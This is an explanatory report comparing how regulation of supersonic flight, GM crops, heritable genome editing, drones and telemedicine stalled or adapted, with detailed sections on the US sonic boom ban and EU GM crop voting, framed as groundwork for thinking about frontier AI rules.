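# Why some regulated technologies stalled for decades while others adapted

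## What counts as a stalled technology, and what as an adapted one?

Governments often write rules for a new technology before anyone has much experience of its effects. Some of those rules change as experience accumulates, while others stay unchanged and keep the technology out of its main use for decades. It is hard to tell beforehand which will happen.

In 1973 the United States barred civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over its territory. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reported that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which wrote the ban, published a proposal to repeal it on 2 July 2026. By early December the FAA had issued no final rule. By contrast, Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older and some disabled people, began paying for telemedicine consultations with patients at home within weeks of the Covid-19 emergency in 2020. European law on genetically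 modified organisms (GMOs) falls somewhere between the two. It dates from 2001, and legislators adopted lighter rules for some gene-edited plants only on 17 June 2026. Those rules will apply from July 2028, according to the European Commission (2026).

A *freeze* is a period of many years in which a technology's main use is unlawful or unapprovable and the rule does not change in response to new evidence. "Unapprovable" means that a route to permission exists on paper but no applicant can complete it. A *workable regime* is a set of rules that allows the main use on stated conditions and that the authorities revise as they learn from experience. Neither term implies that the rules are good or bad, since a freeze may be keeping out something harmful and a workable regime may be allowing harm.

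Whether a technology counts as stalled or adapted depends on whether its main use is lawful, how long the change took, and whether the rule changed when the evidence did. Judging lawfulness requires deciding which use is the main one. US law has been workable since 2016 for filming a roof with a drone flown from the street below, but it mostly still isn't for delivering parcels across a county. Measuring duration requires deciding when to start the clock, since a ban on something nobody can yet do does very little harm. Evidence is the hardest to judge, because rules also change for other reasons. Medicare changed its payment rules for video consultations in 2020 because an epidemic had made waiting rooms dangerous, not because of a new trial. A rule that stays the same also doesn't fail this test if the evidence hasn't changed.

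### The five technologies

Supersonic civil flight means carrying passengers or freight faster than sound (Mach 1). Flying that fast creates shock waves, which people on the ground hear as a loud crack called a sonic boom. The US ban allows supersonic flight offshore if no boom reaches the country's surface.

Genetically modified crops are plants whose DNA scientists have altered in the laboratory, at first mostly by inserting genes from other species and more recently by editing the plants' own genes. Farmers in the Americas have grown them on a large scale since the 1990s, but farmers in the European Union grow almost none.

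*Heritable genome editing* means changing the DNA of eggs, sperm or embryos that are used for a pregnancy, so that descendants inherit the change. Since December 2015, a clause in the US federal budget has barred the Food and Drug Administration from even acknowledging an application to try it.

Commercial drones are small uncrewed aircraft that businesses use for filming, inspection, surveying and delivery. The FAA stated in 2007 that nobody could fly one for business without its specific authority. Since 2016, its rules have allowed routine flights within the pilot's sight. Flights that the pilot cannot watch directly are called beyond visual line of sight, or *BVLOS*.

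Telemedicine is medical care by video or telephone. A US statute of 2000 limited Medicare's payments for it, with few exceptions, to patients who had travelled to a clinic or hospital in a rural area. The 2020 change removed both the rural requirement and the need to travel.

The purpose of comparing these five technologies is to judge how much of what happened to them could happen to *frontier AI*, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

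### The instruments

The supersonic ban is a *proxy rule*, one that limits something easy to observe in place of the harm itself. The FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), which proposes the repeal, says the agency wanted to protect people from sonic booms, not to restrict speed for its own sake. It chose a speed limit in 1973 because it thought the technology for monitoring and controlling booms was too poor for a subtler rule. The proposal would replace the ban with a *performance standard*, which limits the harm and leaves the method open. It would cap the boom's pressure at the surface at 0.11 pounds per square foot and let operators suggest their own way of showing that they comply. An aircraft flying just above Mach 1, high enough and in the right weather, can produce a boom that bends back upwards before it reaches the ground, so the flight could meet the new standard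 even though it breaks the 1973 rule.

Rules also differ in what brings a product under them. A law with a *process trigger* regulates a product because of how it was made, while one with a *product trigger* regulates it because of what it is. In July 2018 the Court of Justice of the European Union used process-based reasoning when it held that organisms made with newer mutagenesis techniques fell under the GMO law. The law firm Osborne Clarke (2026) describes the new European regulation as a move towards judging plants by their final genetic make-up. The move is only partial, because the technique still determines which plants get the product test. The regulation covers plants made by targeted mutagenesis (changes at chosen points in the plant's own DNA) and cisgenesis (adding genes from another plant it could have crossed with).

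*Premarket approval* is a requirement that an authority approve a product before anyone may sell or use it. The European Commission's *New genomic techniques* explains that under the new European rules, gene-edited plants with more complex modifications still need a risk assessment and an authorisation before they go on sale. A *waiver or exemption* permits a named operator or class of operators to do what the general rule forbids. The FAA's *Petition for Authorization To Exceed Mach 1* (2026) records one such permission, which the company Hermeus obtained in April 2026. Waivers are attractive because they let a regulator gather experience without changing the rule, which is perhaps also a reason the rule can last so long. Supersonic waivers cover only research and testing in isolated areas, so an airline could not operate under them, however many were granted.

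A *moratorium* is a halt meant to be temporary, set by law or by agreement among practitioners. In 1974 molecular biologists agreed to suspend certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. They resumed the experiments under safety guidelines after a conference at Asilomar, California, the following year.

The *default outcome* is what the law allows if nobody makes a new decision. For supersonic flight over the United States, the default is that the ban continues. For Medicare patients who have remote consultations at home, the default is that permission ends, because it carries a *sunset clause*, a date on which a rule or permission lapses unless somebody renews it. McGuireWoods' *Understanding Congress' Latest Extension of Medicare Telehealth Flexibilities* (2026) reports that the permission ran out on 30 January 2026 and that a law signed on 3 February restored it until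 31 December 2027. The law firm expected Medicare to pay for consultations during the gap, so the lapse did little damage, but unless Congress acts again before the end of 2027, the old restrictions on home treatment will return for most patients.

A *veto point* is a person or body that must agree before a rule can change. One example is the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the White House office that must clear major federal regulations. The FAA sent it the final rule on drone flights beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS) on 10 July 2026 (Harrison, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*, 2026). On 3 December the rule was still under federal review (Ryan, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, 2026). Legislatures also contain veto points. In July 2026, a bill that would require the FAA to allow boom-free supersonic flight was awaiting Senate action (DLA Piper,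 *Proposed FAA rule would allow civil supersonic flight*, 2026).

### Collingridge's dilemma

The best-known account of why it is hard to time the control of a technology comes from David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, a society can still steer a technology but knows too little about its harms to justify doing so. Collingridge wrote that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). By then people have invested in the technology, arranged their lives around it and have reasons to defend it.

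As Genus and Stirling read him, Collingridge looked for decisions that would be easy to correct. That meant keeping several technical options open, making systems tolerant of error, and preferring many small units to a few very large ones that tie up capital. He did not think better forecasting would solve the problem.

New technologies have since proved easier to control than the starkest version of the dilemma would suggest. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on four decades of environmental and safety regulation, points out that new machines often do harm in familiar ways. Exhaust gases and industrial wastes behave as chemistry predicts, whatever produced them. In civil aviation and nuclear power, where the possible chains of failure are too complicated to calculate fully, engineers and operators built precautions into equipment and routines, and serious accidents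 became rare. The article finds control harder where the risk depends on how people respond to an innovation, or where the technology is a diffuse, loosely defined capability.

The sonic boom fits this scheme only in part. In 1973, engineers understood how an aircraft makes a boom, but researchers could not identify a level of exposure that the people underneath would accept. Regulators were therefore still in the early half of the dilemma.

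In a freeze, the restraint becomes entrenched, whereas Collingridge worried about technologies becoming entrenched before anybody could restrain them. Regulators act early, when they know little, and the ban then prevents some of the experience that would have taught them more. *A theory of international technology regulation* (2025) makes a related argument about agreements between states, using nuclear power and synthetic biology. It argues that uncertainty keeps early agreements weak, and that by the time states know more, they are locked into rules that harden over the years without changing much in substance. The theory is suggestive at most for this comparison, because it concerns treaties and four of the five restrictive rules compared here are domestic American ones.

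### Where the five cases stand

As of early December 2026 the record is as follows.

| Technology | Restrictive rule | Date of rule | First workable rule | Position now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supersonic civil flight | US ban on civil flight above Mach 1 | 1973 | None yet | Ban in force; FAA proposed repeal in July 2026 |
| Genetically modified crops | EU law on GMOs | 2001 | Adopted in 2026 for some gene-edited plants, applying from July 2028 | Old EU rules still apply to all of them; large-scale cultivation in the Americas |
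| Heritable genome editing | US budget clause that blocks applications | 2015 | None | Closed to clinics |
| Commercial drones | FAA policy against business flights without specific authority | 2007 | 2016, for flights within sight | Most BVLOS flights need a waiver; final rule under review |
| Telemedicine | Medicare payment mostly limited to rural clinical sites | 2000 | 2020 | Home treatment covered until 31 December 2027 |

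Few of the technologies in the table fit neatly into either category. Drone regulation comes closest to adapting with experience. The FAA loosened its 2016 rule in 2021 to permit some flights over people, and in August 2025 it proposed separate rules for flights beyond the operator's visual line of sight (Knobbe Martens, *Proposed FAA rule to allow drone operations beyond visual line of sight*). Yet throughout that period, an operator who wanted to inspect a long power line without posting observers along it needed an individual waiver. *Beyond Line of Sight*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, identifies disaster response as the area where this restriction causes problems, because the damaged area may stretch for dozens of miles.

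Gene-edited plants will split in a similar way inside the European Union. The European Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026) sets out two categories. Plants in the simpler one will count as conventional once they pass a verification procedure, and the rest will stay under the GMO rules. In telemedicine, some Medicare coverage is temporary and some is permanent. Physiotherapists and speech therapists lose the right to bill Medicare for telemedicine after 2027, while coverage of mental health telemedicine at home is already permanent, though a requirement for in-person visits returns in 2028.

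Heritable genome editing is the most uniform of the five, and the word "freeze" fits it least well. The evidence that would justify a change, that clinicians can edit an embryo safely, does not yet exist. I think the American clause still meets the definition, as would any rule built this way, because the regulator may not look at an application however good its data.

### What five cases can and cannot show

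These five technologies are a poor sample because they were chosen for their interesting outcomes. There are also more possible causes than cases. If an analyst listed ten yes-or-no features (a strong industry lobby, a visible accident, a sunset clause and so on) and tossed a coin to decide whether each technology had each feature, any one feature would have a 1 in 16 chance of perfectly matching a given split between stalled and adapted, in one direction or the other. The chance that at least one of the ten would do so is 1 − (15/16)^10, or about 48 per cent. A perfect match across five cases is therefore weak evidence unless something else supports it, such as documents showing that the feature affected the outcome.

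The mixed cases help a little because some comparisons hold the technology or the agency fixed while the outcome varies. European and American farmers faced different rules for the same kinds of crop, and the FAA wrote the rules for both drones and supersonic aircraft. The date of the comparison also matters. In 2022 there was no formal proposal to replace either the supersonic ban or the European law on gene-edited plants, so both would have looked more firmly stuck than they do now.

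The largest gap is the lack of technologies that never faced a restrictive rule. Many of those fail too, because they cost too much or few people want them. Concorde could lawfully cross the Atlantic at twice the speed of sound from 1976 until it retired in 2003. No supersonic airliner has replaced it on that route, although the American ban on overland supersonic flight did not prevent one from doing so.

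## Why has supersonic flight over US land been banned since 1973?

Concorde had no successor, which suggests that the market, not the ban, is the reason there are no supersonic airliners. Testing that explanation requires knowing what the ban was meant to prevent and how much flying it ruled out. Both depend on how a sonic boom forms and travels.

### How an aircraft makes a boom

A moving aircraft disturbs the air, and the disturbance spreads at the speed of sound. Below Mach 1, the pressure waves travel ahead of the aircraft. Above Mach 1, the aircraft outruns them, and they pile up into shock waves at the nose, wings, engine inlets and tail. As these shocks travel down, they merge into two, one from the nose and one from the tail. On the ground, the air pressure rises suddenly, within three to six thousandths of a second according to the FAA, then falls below normal and jumps back.

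An aircraft produces a sonic boom for as long as it flies faster than sound, not just once when it "breaks the sound barrier", as people often suppose. On a supersonic flight from New York to Los Angeles, the boom would reach a strip of land tens of miles wide from coast to coast.

Engineers measure a boom with microphones on the ground and usually state its *overpressure*, the peak rise above normal air pressure, in pounds per square foot (psf). Normal pressure at sea level is about 2,116 psf, so a boom of 1 psf raises it by only about 0.05 per cent. People notice it because the pressure changes so abruptly. Some of the energy travels upwards, bends back from the upper atmosphere and reaches the ground much farther away as a *secondary boom*, which is hard to hear outdoors but can make a house vibrate.

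### The Oklahoma City tests

In the early 1960s the US government was funding an American supersonic airliner and wanted to know whether people living under its flight path would tolerate the sonic booms. It tested 150 booms over St Louis in 1961 and 1962, then 1,253 over Oklahoma City from February to July 1964. The Oklahoma City booms were scheduled eight a day, in the morning and early afternoon, to imitate an airline timetable.

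Borsky reported the results for the National Opinion Research Center at the University of Chicago in *Community Reactions to Sonic Booms in the Oklahoma City Area* (1965). Interviewers questioned each of almost 3,000 adults three times, all living within 16 miles of the flight track. They presented the survey as a general one about life in the area, but the tests were so well known that most people brought up the booms themselves.

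| | First 11 weeks | Next 8 weeks | Final 7 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average boom under the flight track | 1.13 psf | 1.23 psf | 1.60 psf |
| More than a little annoyed | 37% | 44% | 56% |
| Felt like complaining | 16% | 23% | 22% |
| Could accept eight booms a day indefinitely | over 90% | 81% | 73% |

Supporters of the airliner could point out that nearly three quarters of residents still thought they could live with the booms after six months, while opponents could point to the other quarter and to the fall in acceptance over time. The trend is hard to interpret because the booms got stronger as the weeks passed. Borsky attributed most of the rise in annoyance to the stronger booms and allowed that repetition might explain some of it, but the study's design could not separate the two. The tests also included no night flights, which an airline would have wanted.

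Oklahoma City was a friendly place to run the test, since almost a third of residents had a personal or family connection with aviation. Counting only complaints would have missed eleven of every twelve annoyed people. News 9's *Mysterious 'Boom' Comes 50 Years After Infamous Oklahoma Sonic Boom Study* gives a total of 12,389 calls and letters, but fewer than 5 per cent of residents contacted the complaint centre. Seventy per cent of those interviewed didn't know where to complain, and only about one in seven thought complaining had a good chance of achieving anything.

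Whether residents said they could accept the booms depended heavily on their other opinions. Some thought that the country needed the airliner, that local booms were unavoidable and that the booms did no damage. At the end of the tests, 92 per cent of this group said they could accept the booms, compared with 57 per cent of those who held the opposite views. Over 40 per cent of residents believed the booms had damaged their homes, though engineers found no significant damage in the test houses they had fitted with instruments. If acceptance varies this much at the same pressure, no single figure in psf marks where booms become acceptable, and setting any limit above zero involves deciding how many objectors to overrule.

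### The 1973 rule

The FAA proposed the ban in April 1970 and adopted it in March 1973. The agency could not define an acceptable sonic boom, so it limited aircraft speed to prevent booms altogether.

The FAA says it recognised in the 1973 rule that aircraft might one day fly supersonically without a boom reaching the surface. This was one reason it created the special flight authorisation, a test waiver that remains the only lawful way to exceed Mach 1 over the United States. Designers could use the waiver to demonstrate boom-free flight, but the rule did not require the FAA to reconsider the ban if one succeeded, and it set no date for a review.

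Few companies tried to get these authorisations. The FAA has issued four in 53 years, the first in 2003 to Scaled Composites for SpaceShipOne, a small rocket-powered spaceplane. Gulfstream received one in 2010 for its 650, a business jet that cruises below Mach 1. Boom Supersonic received one in 2024 for the demonstrator of an airliner it hopes to build, and Hermeus received one in 2026 for an uncrewed aircraft.

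In 1978 the FAA widened the restriction because people on the coast had been hearing booms from aircraft still out at sea. It prohibited flights to and from US airports from causing booms that reach US soil, wherever the aircraft is. The same rule addressed airport noise by letting the existing Concordes operate, although they were louder than new subsonic jets. The FAA said it did not intend to certify later supersonic types unless they met the subsonic limits of their day. It set no noise standard for those aircraft, saying it lacked the technical information.

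### Attempts at revision

The FAA reconsidered supersonic aircraft several times over the next four decades, but by its own account nearly all of this work concerned noise near airports. In 1986 it asked for information on engines, noise certification methods, and the trade-off between noise, performance and cost. In 1990 it proposed holding supersonic aircraft to the same takeoff and landing noise limits as subsonic ones. It withdrew the proposal in August 1994, saying it needed more research, and on the same day published a policy that future supersonic airliners must have no greater noise impact on a community than new subsonic jets. In 2008 it largely repeated this policy, updated to refer to the stricter limits then in force.

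In 2018 Congress directed the FAA to lead in developing rules for civil supersonic aircraft. In April 2020 the agency proposed takeoff and landing limits. The following January, the FAA (2021) streamlined the application procedure for test authorisations, naming the office that handles them and adding noise testing to the permitted purposes. It said that neither measure changed the general ban. So for half a century the FAA revised related rules without formally proposing to change the ban itself.

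The 2021 rule shows that even small changes were difficult. Each test flight needed its own environmental analysis, and Boom asked the FAA to presume no significant impact for flights that met certain criteria. The FAA refused, saying that it could not prejudge applications, that Boom's evidence was anecdotal, and that a general exclusion would have to go through a separate public process. DLA Piper (2026) reported in August that the FAA had since adopted a categorical exclusion for supersonic test flights, so qualifying applications do not need a full environmental assessment.

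The FAA never finalized its 2020 proposal. Instead, it turned to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency through which countries agree on aviation standards. Manufacturers had reason to want a single standard because airliners land in many countries, but this choice tied the US timetable to ICAO's. ICAO's environmental committee endorsed a takeoff and landing standard in February 2025, but ICAO does not expect to finish its standard for sonic booms in cruising flight before 2031.

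### Mach cutoff

The kind of aircraft envisaged in the 1973 rule, one that flies supersonically without an audible boom, needs the right speed and weather but not an unusual shape. Sound travels faster in warm air, so its speed rises from about 295 metres per second at cruising height to about 340 near the ground. As a shock wave descends into warmer air, its lower part speeds up and the wave gradually bends upwards. If it bends far enough, it turns back before reaching the ground, an effect engineers call *Mach cutoff*.

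In steady flight the shock wave keeps pace with the aircraft, and it can do so only in air where the aircraft's speed exceeds the local speed of sound. In still air, then, the boom stays off the ground as long as the aircraft flies slower than sound travels at the surface. The highest usable Mach number is the ratio of the two sound speeds:

340 ÷ 295 ≈ 1.15

An aircraft at Mach 1.1 travels at about 325 metres per second. In a standard atmosphere, sound travels that fast roughly four kilometres above sea level, so the boom bends back upward at that height. At Mach 1.2 the aircraft travels at 354 metres per second, and the boom reaches the ground because sound is slower than that everywhere below the aircraft.

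Wind and cold weather can narrow the margin. If the air is calm at the surface but the aircraft has a tailwind of 20 metres per second, which is ordinary at cruising height, its speed over the ground must still stay below 340 metres per second. It can therefore fly through the air at no more than 320, or Mach 1.08. An equal headwind would raise the limit to about Mach 1.22. In still air with a surface temperature of −10 °C, sound near the ground travels at about 325 metres per second and the limit drops to Mach 1.10. A crew would need a good forecast along the whole route and a way of adjusting speed as conditions changed, and airlines had neither in 1973.

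Mach cutoff also gives up most of the speed advantage that made Concorde attractive. An ordinary jet cruising at Mach 0.85 takes about 4 hours 25 minutes to cover 4,000 kilometres, roughly the distance from New York to Los Angeles. The same distance takes about 3 hours 15 minutes at Mach 1.15, and would take less than two hours at Concorde's Mach 2.

NASA tested the effect in its Farfield Investigation of No-boom Thresholds (FaINT) project and published the results in 2016. It used measurements of the local atmosphere to choose flight speeds and altitudes, and recorded the sound that reached the ground. When the cutoff worked, the microphones picked up only a faint residue of the shock wave, which NASA described as a low rumble about as loud as background street noise. Boom Supersonic demonstrated the technique with its own aircraft on 10 February 2025. The company is now developing an autopilot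 mode to find and hold the right speed, according to Aerospace America.

Those flights showed that boom-free supersonic flight is possible under test conditions, with the weather measured on the spot. It is still unknown whether an airline could repeat the result every day across a continent. The FAA presents the claim that the technique will scale as the manufacturers' own.

NASA is also pursuing a different approach with the X-59, an experimental aircraft with a long, thin nose. Its shape is meant to keep the individual shocks from merging, so that people below hear a soft thump. The boom still reaches the ground but is quieter, which would allow higher speeds than Mach cutoff does. The aircraft first flew on 28 October 2025 and passed Mach 1 on 5 June 2026 (NASA, 2026). By its 25th flight, on 21 August, it had reached its intended Mach 1.4 at 55,000 feet, but NASA (2026) acknowledged that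 the conventional jet flying alongside had drowned out any sound it made. After acoustic tests, which were due to begin later in the year, NASA plans to fly the X-59 over several American communities and survey the residents, as the government did in Oklahoma City.

### The 2025 order and the 2026 proposal

On 6 June 2025, four months after Boom's flight, President Trump signed an executive order directing the FAA to repeal the ban. Greenberg Traurig's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) gives the deadline for repeal as 3 December 2025. The FAA missed that deadline and published its proposal seven months later.

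Under that proposal, an operator would have to show the FAA, by measurement or modelling, that its booms stay within the 0.11 psf limit. It would also have to show that it has a way to keep them there on ordinary flights. For Mach cutoff, this might involve specifying the source of its weather data, the model that predicts where the boom goes, and the controls that stop the aircraft from exceeding the safe speed. If the FAA was satisfied, the operator could fly without seeking approval for each flight or area, subject to any conditions the FAA attached. The FAA estimates that an application would cost about $19,000 to prepare, once for each aircraft type, compared with about $111,000 a year for a test authorisation.

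The limit is about a tenth of the average boom in the first weeks at Oklahoma City. The FAA used the FaINT data and a 1980 study of Concorde's secondary booms in New England to find a level at which Mach cutoff had worked and only faint residues remained. The agency says it still lacks the data to set a limit based on what people will tolerate. It could not settle that question in 1973 either, and now avoids it by again allowing essentially no boom and changing only how an operator proves compliance.

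The proposal therefore does not yet help aircraft like the X-59 if their thumps exceed 0.11 psf. Aero Corner's *The FAA's Supersonic Overland Rule Draws Fire Over Its Sonic-Boom Metric* (2026) describes a dispute over whether to limit peak pressure, since perceived loudness may better predict annoyance. Two booms with the same peak can sound quite different if one builds up more slowly, which is the aim of a low-boom shape. A later switch to a loudness limit could also leave manufacturers with aircraft designed for the wrong test. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), which campaigns for deregulation, supports the repeal but wants the final rule to go further. Beveridge & Diamond's *FAA Proposes to End Ban on Overland Supersonic Flights* (2026) reported that environmental and anti-noise groups were signalling opposition.

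A second rule, due by June 2027 under the executive order, will cover takeoff and landing noise. Until then, the FAA does not expect anyone to apply to certify a new supersonic type based on the first rule alone. If a manufacturer did apply, the agency would have to write a noise standard for that one aircraft.

Comments on the proposal closed on 17 August 2026, and the final rule is still pending. The bill before Congress would require the FAA to remove the barriers within a year. The House passed it on 24 March, and a Senate committee approved its own version on 22 July.

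### Did economics cause the stall?

Supersonic flight over the oceans remained legal, but it did poorly commercially. Concorde entered service in January 1976 on routes from London to Bahrain and from Paris to Rio de Janeiro via Dakar. Only 14 Concordes carried paying passengers, seven for British Airways and seven for Air France, and the British and French governments had paid for the aircraft's development. Concorde could carry about 95 tonnes of fuel and burned most of it taking some 100 people across the Atlantic. It used several times as much fuel per seat as a Boeing 747, which made fares high and left the airlines vulnerable to rises in the oil price. The Bahrain, Rio and Caracas services had all ended by the early 1980s, and by the mid-1990s little service remained except to New York.

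Other supersonic projects failed too. The Soviet Union flew the Tu-144 airliner overland between Moscow and Alma-Ata, where no American rule applied, but ended passenger service after 55 flights in 1977 and 1978. The aircraft was unreliable and expensive, so its failure is only weak evidence of low demand. In the 1990s NASA and Boeing studied a 300-seat airliner that would fly supersonically over water. The programme ended in 1999 when Boeing lost confidence in the aircraft's commercial prospects.

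Congress cut off money for the Boeing 2707, the American airliner for which Oklahoma City had endured the booms, in March 1971. Pan Am and TWA dropped their options to buy Concorde in January 1973, two months before the FAA adopted the ban. These dates are weaker evidence against blaming the ban than they seem, because the FAA had proposed it in April 1970. Politicians and airlines therefore already had good reason to expect that supersonic airliners would be confined to the oceans.

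More recently, the American company Aerion planned a business jet, the AS2, that would fly at Mach 1.4 over water and stay below Mach 1 over the United States until the rules allowed it to fly faster. Aerion claimed orders worth more than $11 billion, but closed in May 2021 because it could not raise the money to build the aircraft. Congress had already told the FAA to help the industry, but investors may still have doubted that the rules would change, or they may have doubted that the jet would be profitable.

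The ocean routes are also not a clean test of the market, because the overland ban made them more expensive to serve. Most of the cost of a new aircraft comes before the first sale, so a manufacturer that sells fewer aircraft must recover more on each one. If development costs $4 billion, it must recover about $13 million per aircraft if it sells 300, and about $27 million if it sells 150. A new transatlantic aircraft would also have needed to use American airports, and the FAA had set no noise standard for new supersonic aircraft since declining to do so in 1978. Concorde's exemption did not extend to a successor.

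Economics explains the absence of supersonic airliners better than the ban does. Concorde had its development costs written off, an exemption from airport noise limits and one of the most lucrative routes in the world, yet it still supported only a tiny fleet. The ban on overland flight doesn't explain its fuel costs. The ban did prevent airlines from testing whether overland routes would have improved the economics, and the answer is no clearer now. In its 2026 analysis, the FAA said it could not predict the routes, fares or profits. The only benefit it quantified was about $2.4 million in paperwork savings over five years.

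Weak demand also helps explain why the ban lasted. For most of the years after 1973, no manufacturer had an aircraft ready that the ban was keeping from flying, so almost nobody had a pressing commercial reason to spend years trying to change it. Residents under the flight paths also had a clear interest in keeping it. The FAA links its 2020 proposal and 2021 rule to renewed interest from industry, and the order to repeal the ban came soon after Boom had flown.

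## Why did GM crops spread in the Americas and not in Europe?

Weak demand can't explain why GM crops failed to spread in Europe, though it helps explain why the supersonic ban lasted so long. Farmers in North and South America bought GM seed as soon as companies offered it, and some European farmers wanted it too. Romanian growers planted more than 100,000 hectares of GM soya in 2006. They had to stop when Romania joined the EU the following January, because the EU had never approved that soya for cultivation. The land and the farmers were the same in both years, so in Romania, at least, the change in law explains why planting stopped.

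### What a GM crop is

To make a GM crop, biologists insert a gene for a useful trait into plant cells. They often use *Agrobacterium*, a soil microbe that naturally transfers some of its own DNA into plants, or they fire DNA-coated metal particles into the cells. The gene lands at an unpredictable place in the plant's genome, so developers grow many altered plants and keep the best. Regulators call each successful insertion an *event* and approve events one at a time. The two most common traits are herbicide tolerance, which lets a farmer spray weeds without killing the crop, and insect resistance, which usually comes from a gene of the bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* (Bt), whose proteins kill certain caterpillars and beetles.

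From the late 1920s, breeders exposed seeds to radiation, and later to chemicals, to cause random mutations, then bred from the few useful plants that resulted. Gene editing lets them choose where the change happens. In the best-known method, CRISPR, which Emmanuelle Charpentier and Jennifer Doudna described in 2012, a guide molecule leads a cutting protein to a chosen stretch of DNA. The cell repairs the cut imperfectly and loses or gains a few nucleotides (the "letters" of DNA), which can switch a gene off. The finished plant may contain no foreign DNA, only a mutation that sunlight or a copying error could have produced. A law triggered by the process used to make a plant treats it like one carrying a bacterial gene.

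### The American rules

In June 1986 the White House science office published the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology. Its premise was that genetic engineering created no new kind of risk, so existing agencies could regulate the products under existing laws. The Department of Agriculture (USDA) would check whether a crop might be a plant pest. The Environmental Protection Agency would regulate pesticides, including any made by the plant itself. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would oversee food safety. In 1992 the FDA announced that it would treat food from GM plants much like other food, and invited companies to consult it voluntarily before selling any.

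The American approach was only roughly the product-based one that *Global Differences in Regulation of Genetically Modified Crops*, a survey from the plant science website Plantae, describes. USDA's authority depended on whether the developer had used DNA from a plant pest, and *Agrobacterium* counts as one. In 2011 the department confirmed that it had no jurisdiction over a herbicide-tolerant lawn grass whose developer had used a particle gun and no pest DNA, although the same grass made with *Agrobacterium* would have needed a review.

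USDA's process for releasing crops from regulation mattered at least as much. Once a company had enough field-trial data, it could ask USDA to declare the crop "nonregulated". If USDA agreed, farmers could plant the crop without further permission. USDA officials made this decision without a vote by state governments, though opponents could sue and sometimes did.

A GM tomato that softened slowly went on sale in 1994. The first large plantings of GM crops followed in 1996, mainly herbicide-tolerant soya, Bt maize and Bt cotton, and covered about 1.7 million hectares worldwide. By 2025 the area had reached 216 million hectares, according to AgriBusiness Global's *AgbioInvestor Updates GM Monitor with 2025 Global GM Crop Data*. Comparable figures for the main countries are available only up to 2024.

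| Where | GM crops planted in 2024 (million hectares) |
|---|---|
| United States | 75.4 |
| Brazil | 67.9 |
| Argentina | 23.8 |
| Canada | 11.7 |
| European Union (Spain and Portugal) | 0.07 |
| Everywhere else | about 31 |

The world total in this table, 209.8 million hectares, comes from AgbioInvestor's *Total GM Crop Areas Increased in 2024* (2025), and the European figure comes from Anses, the French food and environmental safety agency. ISAAA (2026), an organisation that promotes crop biotechnology, counts 79.9 million hectares in the United States, about 6 per cent more than the table shows. The difference does not affect the contrast between the Americas and Europe. Brazil's area grew to 70 million hectares in 2025 while the American area shrank slightly, so Brazil may soon overtake the United States.

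Brazil also began with a freeze. A court blocked the approval of herbicide-tolerant soya in 1998, and farmers in the south responded by planting seed smuggled from Argentina. So many did this that the government could not realistically destroy the harvest, and in 2003 it legalised its sale. Congress passed a permanent law in 2005. Some other countries in the Americas still have restrictions. Peru has had a moratorium on growing GM crops since 2011, and Mexico added a ban on planting GM maize to its constitution in 2025.

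### The European rules, 1990 to 2015

In 1990 the EU passed a new law for genetic modification. The directive required permission to release any organism whose genetic material had been altered in a way that does not occur through mating or natural recombination. A company applied in one member state, and if other governments objected to that state's favourable assessment, all of them voted. A 2001 directive still regulated organisms according to how they were made, and added monitoring, traceability and a ten-year limit on each permission.

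This worked for a few years, though slowly. The EU approved MON810, a Bt maize from the American company Monsanto, in 1998, but approved nothing between October 1998 and May 2004. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block new approvals until the EU had rules on labelling and traceability. Nobody enacted a ban, and companies could still apply, so this period is called the *de facto moratorium*. It ended when the EU, having adopted those rules, allowed imports of a Bt sweetcorn.

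The United States, Canada and Argentina had meanwhile complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO). In 2006, a WTO panel found that the moratorium had caused "undue delay" and that several national bans lacked a proper risk assessment. The panel did not decide whether GM crops were safe or whether the EU could require approval before sale. The ruling so helped exporters argue for faster decisions, but it did little for European farmers who wanted to plant GM crops.

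National bans continued, and by late 2013 eight member states prohibited MON810 under a clause meant for new evidence of risk. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) had found no scientific basis for any of the bans sent to it, according to a statement by the European Commission, the EU's executive, that EUbusiness published. In 2015 the EU allowed governments to ban cultivation on grounds such as land use or farm policy, without claiming a danger. Seventeen countries and four regions soon did so. The Commission had hoped that governments able to ban a crop at home would stop obstructing it elsewhere in the EU.

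*Agricultural Biotechnology Annual 2025* (Guerrero, 2025), a USDA report, confirms that MON810 is still the only GM crop Europeans may grow. Its permission was due to expire in 2008, but Monsanto applied for renewal in 2007, and under EU law the old permission stays valid until the Commission answers. *Through its silence, the European Commission has been keeping Mon810 maize authorised* (Meunier, 2024) points out that the Commission never has. Anses put the 2024 crop at 69,411 hectares in Spain and 906 in Portugal.

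### How a vote ends without a decision

EU member states vote on GM crops by *qualified majority*. A proposal passes if at least 55 per cent of the states, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population, vote for it. Rejecting it requires the same majority against. On 27 March 2017, when the EU had 28 members, governments voted on whether to let farmers grow an insect-resistant maize called 1507. FeedNavigator's *Vote against GM crops for cultivation in Europe* (2017) reports the result.

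| | States | Share of population |
|---|---|---|
| For | 6 | 30.45% |
| Abstaining | 6 | 22.28% |
| Against | 16 | 47.27% |
| Needed to approve, or to reject | 16 | 65% |

Either side needed at least 16 of the 28 states, since 55 per cent of 28 is 15.4. The supporters fell far short on both states and population. The opponents had exactly 16 states but were nearly 18 points short on population, so the vote produced no decision.

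The application avoided rejection because six governments abstained. If all six had voted against it, the opponents would have had 22 states and 69.55 per cent of the population, enough to reject the maize. If all six had voted in favour, the supporters would have had 12 states and 52.73 per cent, too few to approve it. Germany alone, with about 16 per cent of the population, could have raised the opponents' share to roughly 63 per cent. After an earlier deadlock, a member of the European Parliament told the German broadcaster DW that "an abstention is a yes vote", which is only partly right because an abstention also withholds support.

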